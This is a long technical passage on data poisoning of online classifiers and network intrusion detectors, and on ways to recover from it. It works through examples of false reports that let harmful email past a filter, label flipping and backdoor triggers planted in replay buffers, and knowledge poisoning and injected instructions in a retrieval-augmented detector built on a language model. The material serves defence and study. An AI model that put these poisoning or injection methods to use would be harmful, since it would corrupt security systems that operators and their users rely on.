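where C is the largest cost possible in one step. The limit falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. As a number it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, 100 distinct items and 95% confidence, the attacker would have to see about 1.4 million items before the limit fell below the largest total cost possible. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker can manage without knowing the future.

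Two assumptions favour this attacker. The first is that the distribution never changes, so past items are a reliable guide to future ones. The second is that the attacker can intercept every training item, whereas a spammer or fraudster usually controls only their own.

### Damage that appears in a single step

An operator who monitors the detector's accuracy might notice a steady decline. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy almost normal while preparing the model to fail. A final set of items, called the trigger batch, then causes most of the damage in one update.

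Let V be a set of ordinary test items and B the next training batch. One small update on B changes the loss on V by approximately

−η × ∇L(V)·∇L(B).

Normally the gradients of the loss on B and on V point roughly the same way, so their inner product is positive and training on B also reduces the loss on V. During the accumulative phase, the attacker alters the training items to move the model to a point where the gradients oppose each other. An update that improves the model on B then makes it worse on V. To avoid notice, the attacker also keeps each altered batch's update close to the update the clean batch would have caused.

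Pang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network that classifies small colour photographs into ten types. The table shows the network's accuracy just before and just after the trigger batch in their simulation of online learning. The rows with preparation show results for the most damaging variant of each kind of trigger.

| Trigger batch | Preparation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
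|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 83.38% | 84.07% |
| Clean | Yes | 78.39% | 70.17% |
| Poisoned | No | 83.38% | 80.85% |
| Poisoned | Yes | 80.17% | 69.08% |

After preparation, a clean batch that would otherwise have slightly improved the model instead reduced its accuracy by about eight percentage points. With a poisoned trigger, preparation increased the drop in accuracy from 2.5 to 11 points. However, the early steps had a visible effect, as accuracy had already fallen by three to five points before the trigger.

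The paper's best-known result is a much larger fall, from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step with a clean trigger batch. It comes from a test with a limit on the size of each gradient, which the paper introduces for federated learning, where many devices send model updates instead of data. An attacker who sends updates directly has more freedom than one who must submit items, so the figures in the table are a better guide for detectors.

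The preparation took 1,000 updates and followed 20,000 clean ones. Poisoned data therefore made up under 5% of everything the model had seen, but the attacker controlled every item in each batch during those 1,000 updates and knew the model's exact weights.

Pang and colleagues designed the attack to get past an operator who can measure accuracy at any time. When labels arrive late, the operator measures accuracy on old items, so the attacker has less need to hide. An operator who chose a checkpoint by its accuracy might pick one from just before the trigger, and another unlucky batch could break that checkpoint.

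### Ten false reports and a 30-day wait

None of these attacks depends on a difference in delay between false and true labels. To see what such a difference can do, suppose a feature, such as a link to a newly registered domain, appears in email for the first time. Its weight is 0, the filter uses hinge loss with a step size of 0.1, and the feature has the value 1 in every message that contains it.

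On day 1, an attacker sends ten messages containing only this feature to accounts they control and reports them all as harmless. Each report immediately subtracts 0.1 from the weight, and after all ten the weight is −1. An eleventh report would not change the weight, because the hinge loss is then zero.

The attacker now sends 20 harmful messages a day with the same feature, and the honest label for each message arrives 30 days later. By the time the first honest label arrives on day 31, 600 messages have got through. Each honest label adds 0.1 to the weight, so ten labels bring it back to 0 and the eleventh makes the score positive. The filter therefore starts to block the messages later on day 31. If the attacker sent only one harmful message a day, the eleventh label would arrive on day 41, but only about 40 messages would have got through.

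The false reports contribute little to the damage in this version. A weight of 0 would not have blocked the messages either, and without the false reports, one honest label would have been enough to start blocking them instead of eleven. At 20 messages a day, the ten extra labels delay blocking by about half a day.

False reports do far more harm if the filter would otherwise have caught the messages. Suppose each harmful message also contains an old feature with a weight of 0.5. Without the false reports, the score is 0.5 and the filter blocks every message from the start. With them, the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and 600 messages get through before the first honest label. The filter then recovers after three honest labels, because each one raises both weights, taking the score from −0.5 to −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The number of messages that get through therefore depends mostly on the length of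 the delay, and hardly at all on how many labels the filter needs afterwards.

The operator could apply all labels only after 30 days. The false reports would then take effect on the same day as the first honest labels, and only a few messages would get through, but genuine corrections would also be delayed. A less drastic option would be to use a smaller step for unconfirmed reports. With a step of 0.01, ten reports would lower the score only from 0.5 to 0.4, and the attacker would need 50 to bring it to zero.

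### Guarantees when labels arrive late

Li and colleagues proved how well online gradient descent can do with delayed labels. Their measure is regret, the learner's total cost minus that of the best single model anyone could have chosen with knowledge of the whole stream:

regret = Σ C(w(t), t) − min over w of Σ C(w, t),

where C(w, t) is the cost of using the weights w on item t. The proof has three assumptions. The cost must be convex in the weights, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. A change in the weights may change the cost by at most Q times the length of that change. The weights themselves may have a length of at most Z. If every label arrives D items late and the learner uses a suitable step size, then

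regret ≤ 2QZ × √((1 + 4D)T).

The recommended step size is Z/(Q√((1/4 + D)T)), so it shrinks as the delay grows. The email example shows why. In its simplest version, the first 600 harmful messages all arrive while the weight is −1. The delayed update calculates each gradient for that old weight, so every label adds 0.1 when it arrives, even after the first 20 have raised the weight to +1. The weight would climb to about 60 unless capped, and the filter would then block legitimate mail with the same link. If the stream consisted only of these messages, the delay would be 600 items, the recommended step would be 1/49 of its size without a delay, and the 600 labels together would move the weight by only about 1.2.

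Because the bound grows with √T, the average regret per item tends towards zero, but the bound can take a very long time to become useful. Under the same assumptions, no model's regret can exceed 2QZ per item, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds 1 + 4D. If labels take 30 days and traffic is steady, that is about 120 days. Guaranteeing an average regret of a tenth of the maximum would take 400 times the delay, or nearly 33 years. These are worst-case figures, and a detector will usually do much better.

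The journal version, *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay* (Li, Liang and Tizghadam), allows the delay to vary without the learner knowing it in advance. If D_max is the longest delay and D_total the sum of all the delays, then

regret ≤ 2QZ × √(T × D_max + 4 × D_total),

plus a constant. This requires all but a fixed number of labels to arrive by the end of the stream, which rules out detectors whose labels often never come, such as many network intrusion detectors. Getting some labels early helps. If nine labels in ten arrive immediately and the tenth takes 30 days, the bound is 47% lower than if all of them take 30 days.

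### Manipulated features are not poisoned data

The malicious users in these papers alter their own items to get a better result from the current model, or from a recent one if they find out about model changes late. They do not try to change what the model learns, and Li and colleagues class this behavior as evasion, not poisoning. The altered items enter the training data with true labels, so the classifier learns about the manipulation from them.

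The proof does not assume that the labels are true, so the bound would also hold for false ones. But the bound would then compare the learner with the model that best fits the false labels. If an attacker supplied most of the labels for some kind of item, low regret would mean that the learner had learned what the attacker wanted. The immediate false reports in the email example would also lower the bound for varying delays, because they reduce the sum of the delays.

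There is a second algorithm for users who always know the current model. It assumes that the learner knows what these users want and what an alteration costs them. Let A be the table of weights, with one column per class, b the user's cost for each class score, and g the weight they give to the cost of altering features. The user's best choice is to change the true features x to

x̂ = x − Ab/(2g).

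Once the label shows that the item was malicious, the learner can reverse this formula to recover x. It then trains on a cost that takes the user's reaction into account. The bound has a similar form but lets the cost of malicious items change with the weights at a different rate than the cost of normal items.

The researchers tested both algorithms on 377,526 recorded network connections, which the classifier sorted into four levels of urgency. Malicious users wanted a level that would get their traffic better service. In runs of 100,000 connections, half of them malicious, with labels ten connections late, the simpler algorithm was 91% accurate and the one that models the users was 93% accurate. With hinge loss, both remained stable for delays of up to 100 connections. Beyond that their accuracy fell, and from a delay of 200 the simpler one did slightly better. With another common loss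 function, both stayed above 88% even at a delay of 500. The journal paper reports that the versions for changing delays reached 88% and 93% when the delay varied at random between 0 and 20 connections.

These delays are short compared with those in fraud or malware detection. At 10,000 items a day, 500 items arrive in 72 minutes. Short delays suit the application, where the true label could come from a slower inspection of the packets or from a stronger classifier on a remote server. The experiments also drew connections at random from a fixed collection, so the data did not drift before the labels arrived.

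### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

A robustness certificate is a calculated limit on the harm that any attack of a given kind can do. Much of the research on certificates has assumed a static attacker, who poisons a dataset before training begins. *Certifying robustness to adaptive online data poisoning*, which was due to appear at the AISTATS conference in 2025, considers attackers who watch the model learn and adjust their poison in response. ServiceNow summarises the paper in *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*.

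In this work, a learner updates its estimate after each data point, and each point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. The operator chooses the defence by jointly minimising the expected loss when nobody attacks and an upper bound on the loss under the worst adaptive attack. If the operator minimised only the upper bound, the best defence might be to ignore all new data.

The worked example is a system that estimates the average of a set of numbers. Suppose a filter keeps every accepted number within 10 units of the true average, and 5% of the accepted numbers come from an attacker. An attacker who always sends the most extreme number moves the estimate by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units on average. An attacker who can see the current estimate can do more harm by pushing it further in whichever direction it is already wrong. A filter that accepts only numbers within 2 units would cut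 the average shift to 0.1, but if legitimate numbers vary widely, it would also reject many of them and make the estimate less precise.

ServiceNow reports testing the defence on 50 normal distributions with different parameters. The researchers tuned it on ten of them and then measured how far the estimates were from the true averages. The estimates were much closer with the defence than without it, at various step sizes and shares of poisoned data.

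ServiceNow expects the method to be useful for classifiers too, including fraud detectors. The test only involved estimating an average, which uses no labels, so it could not include label delay. A certificate for a fraud detector would have to set a limit on how many recent payments carry a false provisional label, and the operator cannot count those payments until customers complain.

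## Intrusion detectors with a stored memory of past examples

The online classifiers in the previous section train on each item once. A poisoned item changes the model at that update, and later clean items may undo the change. Some network intrusion detectors also store a selection of past items and reuse them, so a wrong label can do harm long after the item arrives.

### Why detectors train on old traffic again

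A neural network that trains only on new data at each update often loses what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining it on all past data avoids this, but takes more data and computing time with every update. A replay buffer is a compromise in which the pipeline keeps a small sample of old labelled items and mixes them with the new ones at each update.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a buffer helps and what happens when an attacker alters it. The study used CICIDS2017, a public collection of network flows (summaries of the packets that two endpoints exchange) with one benign class and seven types of attack. Its detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The detector learned the eight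 classes in four stages, two at a time. After each stage, the pipeline put a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training flows into the buffer. At 1%, the buffer received about 5,230 benign flows but only 33 from the Slowhttptest attack.

The table shows the detector's accuracy on all eight classes after the last stage.

| Training data at each stage | Benign traffic in the first stage only | Benign traffic in every stage |
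|---|---|---|
| New flows only | 0.5% | 77.1% |
| New flows and a 1% buffer | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| New flows and a 10% buffer | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without a buffer or fresh benign traffic, the detector classified nearly every flow as one of the two newest attacks. Adding benign traffic to every stage raised accuracy to 77.1%, but 76.6% of the test flows are benign, so the detector no longer detected most of the older attacks.

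### How a wrong label comes back

The buffer works because a few stored flows stand in for many, which also gives each stored label more influence. Suppose one of the 33 stored Slowhttptest flows is labeled "benign". It was one flow in 3,299 in the original training data, but in every later stage it is one of only 33 that represent this attack, and the model may go through the data up to 100 times per stage.

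Late labels also leave mislabelled items in the buffer. In the earlier example of 20 attack items a day and a 30-day label delay, a buffer that keeps 10% of all items stores about 14 of the attacker's items each week, all labelled "harmless". These copies stay mislabelled unless the pipeline can find and correct them when the true labels arrive. If it does, the number of wrong labels in the buffer levels off at about 60, compared with about 730 after a year if the pipeline neither corrects labels nor removes old items. Holding new items back from the buffer for a while, as the malware detector SEED does, would avoid some of these errors.

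### Flipped labels and hidden triggers

Ariffin and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the buffer, for instance by breaking into the system that stores or labels the flows, but who has no access to the model. This attacker has more power than one who can only send traffic.

In the first attack, the attacker gives every flow in the memory buffer the label of a different class, chosen at random. The "poison rates" of 1%, 5% and 10% are the sizes of this buffer, so all its labels are wrong even at the lowest rate. The experiment therefore can't show how many wrong labels a detector would tolerate.

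The second attack plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any item with a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker changes the packet-timing features of some stored flows and labels these flows benign. Later, the attacker can reproduce the trigger in a real attack by sending packets at the right pace.

The table shows the results after the last stage. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign traffic.

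| Buffer size | Flipped labels: accuracy | Flipped labels: macro-F1 | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.95% | 0.996 | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.53% | 0.207 | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.52% | 0.224 | 99.82% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.52% | 0.208 | 97.76% | 0.893 |

Flipping the labels made the detector forget the old classes. From the figures Ariffin and colleagues report, it appears that the detector could still learn the new ones, although they conclude that it could not. They base that conclusion on the gap in overall accuracy between this detector and one trained on all the data at once. That gap is large whenever a detector forgets the old classes, whether or not it learns the new ones.

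The two newest attacks, Heartbleed and a password-guessing attack on SSH (a remote login service), make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows, or 0.52%, which is almost exactly the accuracy that remained. A detector that recognised all the SSH attacks, one of the two Heartbleed flows and nothing else would have a macro-F1 of 0.208, which also matches. The detector probably still recognised the new attacks because their training flows came from the current stage and had correct labels.

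The detector in this test saw benign traffic only in the first stage, so afterwards its only benign examples came from the corrupted buffer. On a real network, benign traffic arrives every day, so the same attack would probably do less damage. It would also be easy to notice without true labels, because a detector that mistakes most benign traffic for attacks raises far too many alarms.

The backdoor is much harder to notice. Ariffin and colleagues estimated its success rate nine times, and six of the estimates lie between 95.1% and 100%. The other three range from 150% to 220%, which is impossible for a share of flows. They explain that their method takes the number of extra attack flows the poisoned detector misses compared with the clean one and divides it by the number of flows that received the trigger in that round. The extra misses can include flows with a trigger from an earlier round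 and misses caused by ordinary differences between two trained models. The six plausible estimates still suggest a strong backdoor, although they come from one dataset and one random seed.

Even the fall in accuracy to 97.76% may overstate what an operator would see, because the test set apparently included the flows with the trigger. A tenth of the test flows from the three targeted attack types is about 4,940, or 2.2% of the set, roughly how far accuracy fell. Macro-F1 fell further, but an eighth of that score depends on the two Heartbleed flows.

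Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the buffer against tampering, checking it for anomalies and periodically verifying the stored labels and features, but they tested none of these measures. A checksum kept on another system could reveal edits to a stored flow but not a label that was wrong when it was stored, so the operator would also have to compare stored labels with true ones as they arrive.

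### Looking up labelled cases

Some detectors keep the model fixed and store labelled examples of traffic in a searchable collection. For each new flow, the system retrieves the most similar examples and gives them to a language model, which classifies the flow. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Such a memory has no retraining interval, so a new case or a corrected label can influence the next decision. A false label also takes effect at once and keeps misleading the language model whenever a similar flow arrives, until someone corrects it. It has no influence on flows so different that the mislabeled case is not retrieved.

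*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 2,000 stored flows, 200 benign and 200 for each of nine attack types. The system turns each flow into a short text and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then passes the five best matches to Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

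The detector performed poorly even without an attack. On 499 test flows, its macro-F1 was 0.270, compared with 0.678 for XGBoost. It also took about 1.9 seconds per flow. Apurba and colleagues therefore suggest using it alongside a fast conventional classifier, where its written explanations could help analysts.

The poisoned cases added to the store were descriptions of attacks, labelled "benign". Because the descriptions and their embeddings were unchanged, the system readily retrieved these cases for similar attacks. Poisoned cases made up between 1% and 30% of the store.

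### A defence that changed the ranking but not for the better

The defence by Apurba and colleagues lowers the rank of suspicious cases without deleting them. One component penalises cases that are not very similar to the new flow, and another looks for text that tries to give the language model instructions. The third checks whether a case's label fits its embedding. It measures the distance from the embedding to the centroid of every class and, if the nearest centroid belongs to a different class from the label, applies the penalty

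s = (d_label − d_nearest) / d_label,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose a case labelled "benign" lies 1.0 from the benign centroid and 0.6 from the centroid of an attack class. The penalty is 0.4. The system multiplies it by 0.3 and subtracts the result, 0.12, from the case's retrieval score.

The table shows the average macro-F1 over three runs.

| Poisoned cases | Without defence | With full defence |
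|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues then tested the components separately in one run at 10% and 30% poison. With the label check alone, macro-F1 was 0.210 and 0.153, almost the same as with the full defence (0.210 and 0.155) and lower than with no defence (0.222 and 0.170). The similarity penalty alone changed nothing, and the check for instructions changed very little.

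This shows that the label check accounts for nearly all of the defence's effect on poisoning. But scores were slightly lower with the check than without it, so the result is not evidence that the check protects the detector. Apurba and colleagues call it the main contributor to robustness and report that the defended detector "recovers" 57% of its clean score at 30% poison. That figure is the share of performance that remains under attack, not a gain from the defence, and the undefended detector keeps 62% by the same measure.

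The results don't show that checking labels against embeddings is useless, either. The losses were at most about 0.015, and Apurba and colleagues attribute them to the new ranking, which can push out useful clean cases. Poor retrieval may have contributed. In a separate test without poison, a case of the correct class was among the five best matches for only 19% of flows. If the classes overlap that much, many correctly labelled cases will lie closer to the wrong centroid, and the check will penalise them too. Macro-F1 also averages over all ten classes, so it doesn't show whether the check reduced the number of attacks classified as benign. The same check might do better in a store where the classes are further apart.

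The test favoured the defence in one respect, because the researchers calculated the centroids before adding any poison and did not try an attacker who places false cases near the benign centroid.

They also tried adding only one or two poisoned cases, and macro-F1 did not change. They explain that several clean cases outweigh a single false one. However, this test averaged results over many kinds of flow. An attacker who wanted to hide one particular attack could add five near-copies of it labelled "benign", and these might be the five cases retrieved whenever that attack arrived. Nobody appears to have tested this on an intrusion detector. The researchers also hid instructions to the language model in a stored case. These changed its verdict in at most 2.4% of trials with five retrieved cases, but in 35% to 55% when the altered case was the only one retrieved.

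### Declining uncertain cases and updating later

A detector could also learn from fewer items and wait until their labels are more reliable. Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin proposed such a detector in *Toward Feasible Machine Learning Model Updates in Network-based Intrusion Detection*. Three classifiers each give an event a verdict and a confidence score. If none is confident enough, the system leaves the event unclassified, raises no alert and stores it. After 30 days or more, the operator labels the stored events, for example with signatures of attacks that have since become public, and uses only these events to update the model.

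They tested the design on traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, recorded for 15 minutes a day throughout 2014. They trained the classifiers on January's traffic. Without further updates, the system declined to classify an average of 8.5% of events over the rest of the year. At about 22 million flows a day, that is nearly 1.9 million a day, far too many for analysts to review. With monthly updates, it declined only 2%, and the updates needed 2.2% as many labelled events as ordinary monthly retraining. Storing events for 90 days instead of 30 raised the share of declined events by 1.7 percentage points.

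A later version, *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin, 2026), shows more clearly what the detector loses. It uses traffic from the same link and year, and compares the design with classifiers of the same type that cannot decline.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Normal traffic recognised | Events declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no updates | 86.4% | 96.0% | None |
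| Ordinary, retrained monthly | 94.2% | 95.3% | None |
| Declines uncertain events, no updates | 84.7% | 95.2% | 1.09% |
| Declines uncertain events, monthly updates | 93.9% | 91.8% | 0.62% |

The paper reports the first two figures in the last row as increases over the version without updates, but they make sense only as the rates themselves.

The detector that declines uncertain events remained usable for eleven months without an update, but an ordinary detector that also went without updates did slightly better. Declining uncertain events therefore did not compensate for the missing updates. Compared with ordinary monthly retraining, the detector without updates missed about 95 more attacks per 1,000. Monthly updates on the declined events recovered most of this loss but increased false alarms.

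The 2026 study also tried waiting 30, 60 and 90 days before using declined events, and the share of declined events rose only from 0.38% to 0.56%. Horchulhack and colleagues also describe the effect on accuracy as minimal. But they report a 32.1% difference in AUC between the shortest and longest waits, which would be large, so it is unclear how much the longer wait reduced accuracy. In both studies, the "true" labels came from algorithms that marked unusual traffic as attacks, so the results partly measure agreement with those algorithms.

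### Keeping flagged attacks out of the memory

Members of the same group had earlier used the option to decline as part of a defence against poisoning. *Stream Learning and Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in the Adversarial Settings*, by Viegas, Santin and colleagues, starts from a detector that stores a sliding window of recent events and treats a new event as normal if the window contains enough similar ones. If flagged events also enter the window, an attacker can repeat an attack until it looks normal. About 50 repetitions would be enough with a window of 10,000 events and a requirement of 50 similar ones, the settings they used for their own design. In their test, a detector of this kind caught only the first attacks.

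Their version never adds a flagged event to the window. Like other anomaly gates, this still allows gradual poisoning. To make that harder, the system keeps a second window for known attacks and classifies an event only if it fits exactly one of the two windows. The attacker must therefore send events that look normal and don't resemble known attacks. The researchers trained the system on one type of flooding attack at a time, and it left at most 0.98% of normal packets unclassified. It declined to classify other types of flood, whereas a conventional classifier let some of them through as normal.

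### What postponed updates change for a poisoner

Neither study by Horchulhack and colleagues included an attacker who tries to poison the updates. Any effect on poisoning can therefore only be inferred from the design, and would depend on what the attacker needs.

Postponing updates should reduce exposure to gradual poisoning, because the attacker has to wait for an update at each step. At one update a month, the 50 retrainings in the earlier request-length example would take more than four years. The detector also trains only on events it declined, so the attacker can't move the boundary with traffic the detector confidently accepts as normal.

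An attacker who needs only a certain number of false examples may lose nothing by waiting. At 20 a day, 1,800 accumulate in 90 days and enter training together. The poisoning fails if the true labels arrive during storage and the pipeline corrects the examples before training. Otherwise, waiting only postpones the damage. Horchulhack and colleagues mention research suggesting that up to 300 days can pass before an attack becomes public. A labelling tool that treats everything without a known signature as normal would still mislabel such an attack after 90 days.

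Training on so few events could help an attacker who can make the detector uncertain. Suppose the detector receives 22 million flows a day and declines to classify 2% of them, or 440,000. An attacker who adds 4,400 flows that it also declines to classify supplies 0.02% of the traffic but about 1% of the data for the next update. The attacker must still get these flows labeled falsely or choose their features so that training on them harms the detector even when the labels are correct.

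The stored events also need the same protection as a replay buffer. An attacker who can edit them has up to 90 days to do so before the update, and the changes will not affect the detector's behaviour until then.

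## Rollback and recovery tests after poisoning is found

An operator who discovers poisoning has to decide which saved model to restore and what to do with the data that has arrived since it was saved. Both decisions depend on how long the attack went unnoticed.

### How many checkpoints to keep

In the earlier example, an attacker submits 20 harmful items a day from day 1, labels arrive 30 days late, and the detector is retrained every seven days on the presumption that unlabelled items are harmless.

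The first true label arrives on day 31. By then the operator has trained four models on mislabelled attack items, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. An operator that keeps only its three latest models has no clean one left. It needs to keep five, including the one in use, to still have the clean model from day 0.

The team needs fewer copies in this example because the attack starts just after a retraining. If it had started on a retraining day, the operator would have trained tainted models on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, and the team would need six copies.

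Let D be the label delay, R the retraining interval, and I the investigation time, meaning the days between the first true label and the moment the team stops updating the detector. In the worst case, the attack taints one model on its first day and another after every full interval of R days. The number of copies to keep, including a clean one, is therefore

N = ⌊(D + I)/R⌋ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The clean copy can be up to D + I + R days old.

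| Label delay | Investigation time | Retraining interval | Copies needed | Greatest age of the clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 7 days | 6 | 37 days |
| 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 8 | 51 days |
| 30 days | 14 days | 1 day | 46 | 45 days |
| 90 days | 14 days | 7 days | 16 | 111 days |

An operator who retrains nightly and cannot store 46 copies could keep every copy from the past week and one copy from each earlier week. The newest clean copy still stored might then be up to six days older than if the operator had kept every copy.

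The average label delay is a poor choice for D, because an attacker looks for items whose true labels take longer than average to arrive. If the attack uses correctly labelled items, no late label will reveal it, and the rule should use an estimate of how long it takes to notice the attack instead of D + I.

The last clean copy can also be hard to find, because the earliest attack item the team has found may not be the first one sent. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason simple rollback may fail in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Running the saved models on known attack items helps if the older models catch them and the newer ones miss them, but in the example all of the models missed them.

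### What a rollback leaves behind and what it loses

The model from day 0 also misses the attack, because the attacker chose items that it did not flag. Rolling back removes the effect of the false labels, but the team still has to train the detector to recognise the new type of attack.

The false labels also remain in the training data. If the team restores the old model on day 31 and changes nothing else, the rollback will last only four days, because the scheduled retraining on day 35 will use 700 attack items, 600 of them still labelled harmless.

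Other components can also carry the poison. A replay buffer may hold mislabelled items, and a bank's record of a customer's normal spending may include undetected thefts. Dolejš and colleagues found that poisoning can also shift the alarm threshold. A threshold fits the scores of one model, so an old model with a new threshold may perform worse than either model with its own threshold. A checkpoint should therefore include the weights, the threshold, the feature extractor, any stored examples, the settings of the update gates and a list of the training items with the labels known when the checkpoint was saved.

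By day 28, the model had learned from 560 attack items and 280,000 ordinary items that arrived after day 0. Rolling back to the day 0 model removes the influence of 500 ordinary items for each attack item. It also undoes corrections to older labels. On day 0, the operator had only provisional labels for the previous 30 days, and the true labels have arrived since. The restored model again treats some harmful items from that month as harmless.

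The team can regain both kinds of learning by retraining if it has kept the items and their corrected labels. Rollback is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while the team prepares a clean training set. In the meantime, the team could run the old and current models together and raise an alarm if either flags an item. This would keep recent learning in use but cause more false alarms.

### Retraining when some of the poison is still hidden

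The most direct repair is to delete the known attack items and train a new model on the rest. If the team has found all the attack items, the new model contains no trace of the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a team has found only some of them.

One study poisoned image classifiers in two ways. The backdoor test added a small white pattern to some training images and labelled them as one chosen class. The confusion test swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. The researchers then treated between 10% and 100% of the altered images as known, retrained the classifiers without those images, and measured accuracy on the kind of image the attack affected.

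In the confusion test, accuracy rose steadily as more of the altered images were revealed. In the backdoor test, retraining brought no improvement until at least 80% of them were revealed, even though only 500 of the 50,000 training images carried the pattern. About 100 unrevealed images were therefore enough to give the new model the same backdoor.

Late labels reveal the attack items slowly. On day 31, the team in the example has true labels for 20 of the 560 attack items in its latest model, or 3.6%. If it waits for labels, it will not have them for 80% of the items until day 53. The 80% figure comes from a backdoor in images and may not apply to this attack, which has no trigger and is more like the confusion test. But judging by the confusion test, deleting 3.6% would probably not help much either.

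In their experiment, Goel and colleagues revealed a random sample of the altered images, whereas late labels reveal the oldest attack items first. If the attacker has gradually changed the items, the first 20 may not represent the later ones. The team would do better to have analysts check a random sample of recent items that resemble the confirmed ones.

### Tracing the poison from one confirmed attack

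A single confirmed attack can also help find other items whose labels have not arrived. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts with one input the model misclassified and searches the training data for the items responsible. It works in four steps:

1. For each training item, calculate how the parameters of the model's last layer would have to change for the model to forget that item. Items with similar effects on the model get similar values.
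2. Divide the items into two clusters according to these values.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every class the same probability on those items while keeping its answers on the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer to the attack input, the cluster is innocent.
4. Set the innocent cluster aside, divide the remaining items again and repeat until no further cluster can go.

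In one test on images, the original model's loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in that answer. Making the model forget a harmless cluster of data lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence. Making it forget the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence. Removing harmless data strengthened the attack slightly because the poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data.

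Shan and colleagues also tested the method on a malware detector trained on 600,000 files, in which an attacker had planted a backdoor without changing any labels. On average, the method found 98.2% of the poisoned files, and 99.2% of the files it flagged were poisoned. It took 57.7 minutes on one graphics processor. A defence called Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal representation of the data, found only 15.1% of the poisoned files, and 2.1% of the files it flagged were poisoned.

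At the same rates, the method would find about 550 of the 560 attack items in the example and wrongly flag about four others. The team could then correct or remove nearly all the poison on day 31 instead of waiting for the labels. However, the malware detector misclassified the attack file because of the poison, while the detector in the example missed the new type from the start. Making this detector forget the attack items might therefore not reduce its confidence in the wrong answer, and the method could miss them. The researchers did not test such a case.

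The method needs the full training set, so an operator who has deleted old data cannot use it. It also searches only for the items behind the input under investigation, so an independent attack would need a separate trace.

Attackers who knew about the method could not easily evade it. When Shan and colleagues moved poisoned face images closer to benign ones, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method still found 96.7% of the poison. They warn, however, that an attacker could craft an input that frames an innocent data supplier, and recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

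*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends poison forensics to federated learning, where participants train a shared model. Its method, FLForensics, looks for the participants behind an attack instead of individual training items.

### Rebuilding a shared model from saved updates

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to participating devices, each device calculates an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. Once the server identifies the malicious devices, it can exclude them and retrain from the beginning, but every honest device must repeat all its work. FedRecover lets the server estimate most of the honest devices' updates from a stored history of the original training.

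The server keeps the shared model and every device's update from each round of the original training. After excluding the malicious devices, it starts a new model. In each round, it estimates what an honest device would have sent by

ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄).

Here w̄ and ḡ are the old model and the device's old update from the same round, ŵ is the new model, and H describes how the update changes with the model's weights. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a device's update is always w − 3, so H is 1. In the original training, the weight was 1 and the device sent −2. If the new model's weight is 0, the estimate is −2 + 1 × (0 − 1) = −3, which is exactly what the device would send.

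For a real model, H is too complicated to calculate exactly, so the server approximates it from recent differences between the old and new training. Because errors can build up, the server requests exact updates from the devices in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests alone come to about 222, or 11% of the original work.

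Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 devices, 40 of them malicious. Before recovery, the attacker's backdoor worked every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced its success rate to 1% with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the devices on average. Replaying the old updates without estimating any changes produced a model hardly better than guessing.

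Even when the server missed some malicious devices, the method's results stayed close to those of full retraining in tests with an attack meant to raise the overall error rate. The exception was one way of combining updates, where the results were not close when the server missed 40% or more of the malicious devices.

The history takes up a lot of space. With 100 devices and 2,000 rounds, the server stores 200,000 updates, each as large as the model. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, that is 800 gigabytes.

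FedRecover would suit companies that train a shared intrusion detector without exchanging their traffic. An operator who holds all the data can retrain without anyone else's help. The method also assumes that the poison came from malicious participants. If an attacker sends harmful items to honest companies, and these companies presume the items are harmless, there is no malicious participant to exclude. The stored updates reflect the false labels, and the server would rebuild the poisoned model from them.

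### Unlearning as a repair

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training items without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it mainly for people who want a company to delete their data. A company handling such a request knows exactly which items to remove, but a team dealing with poisoned data often does not.

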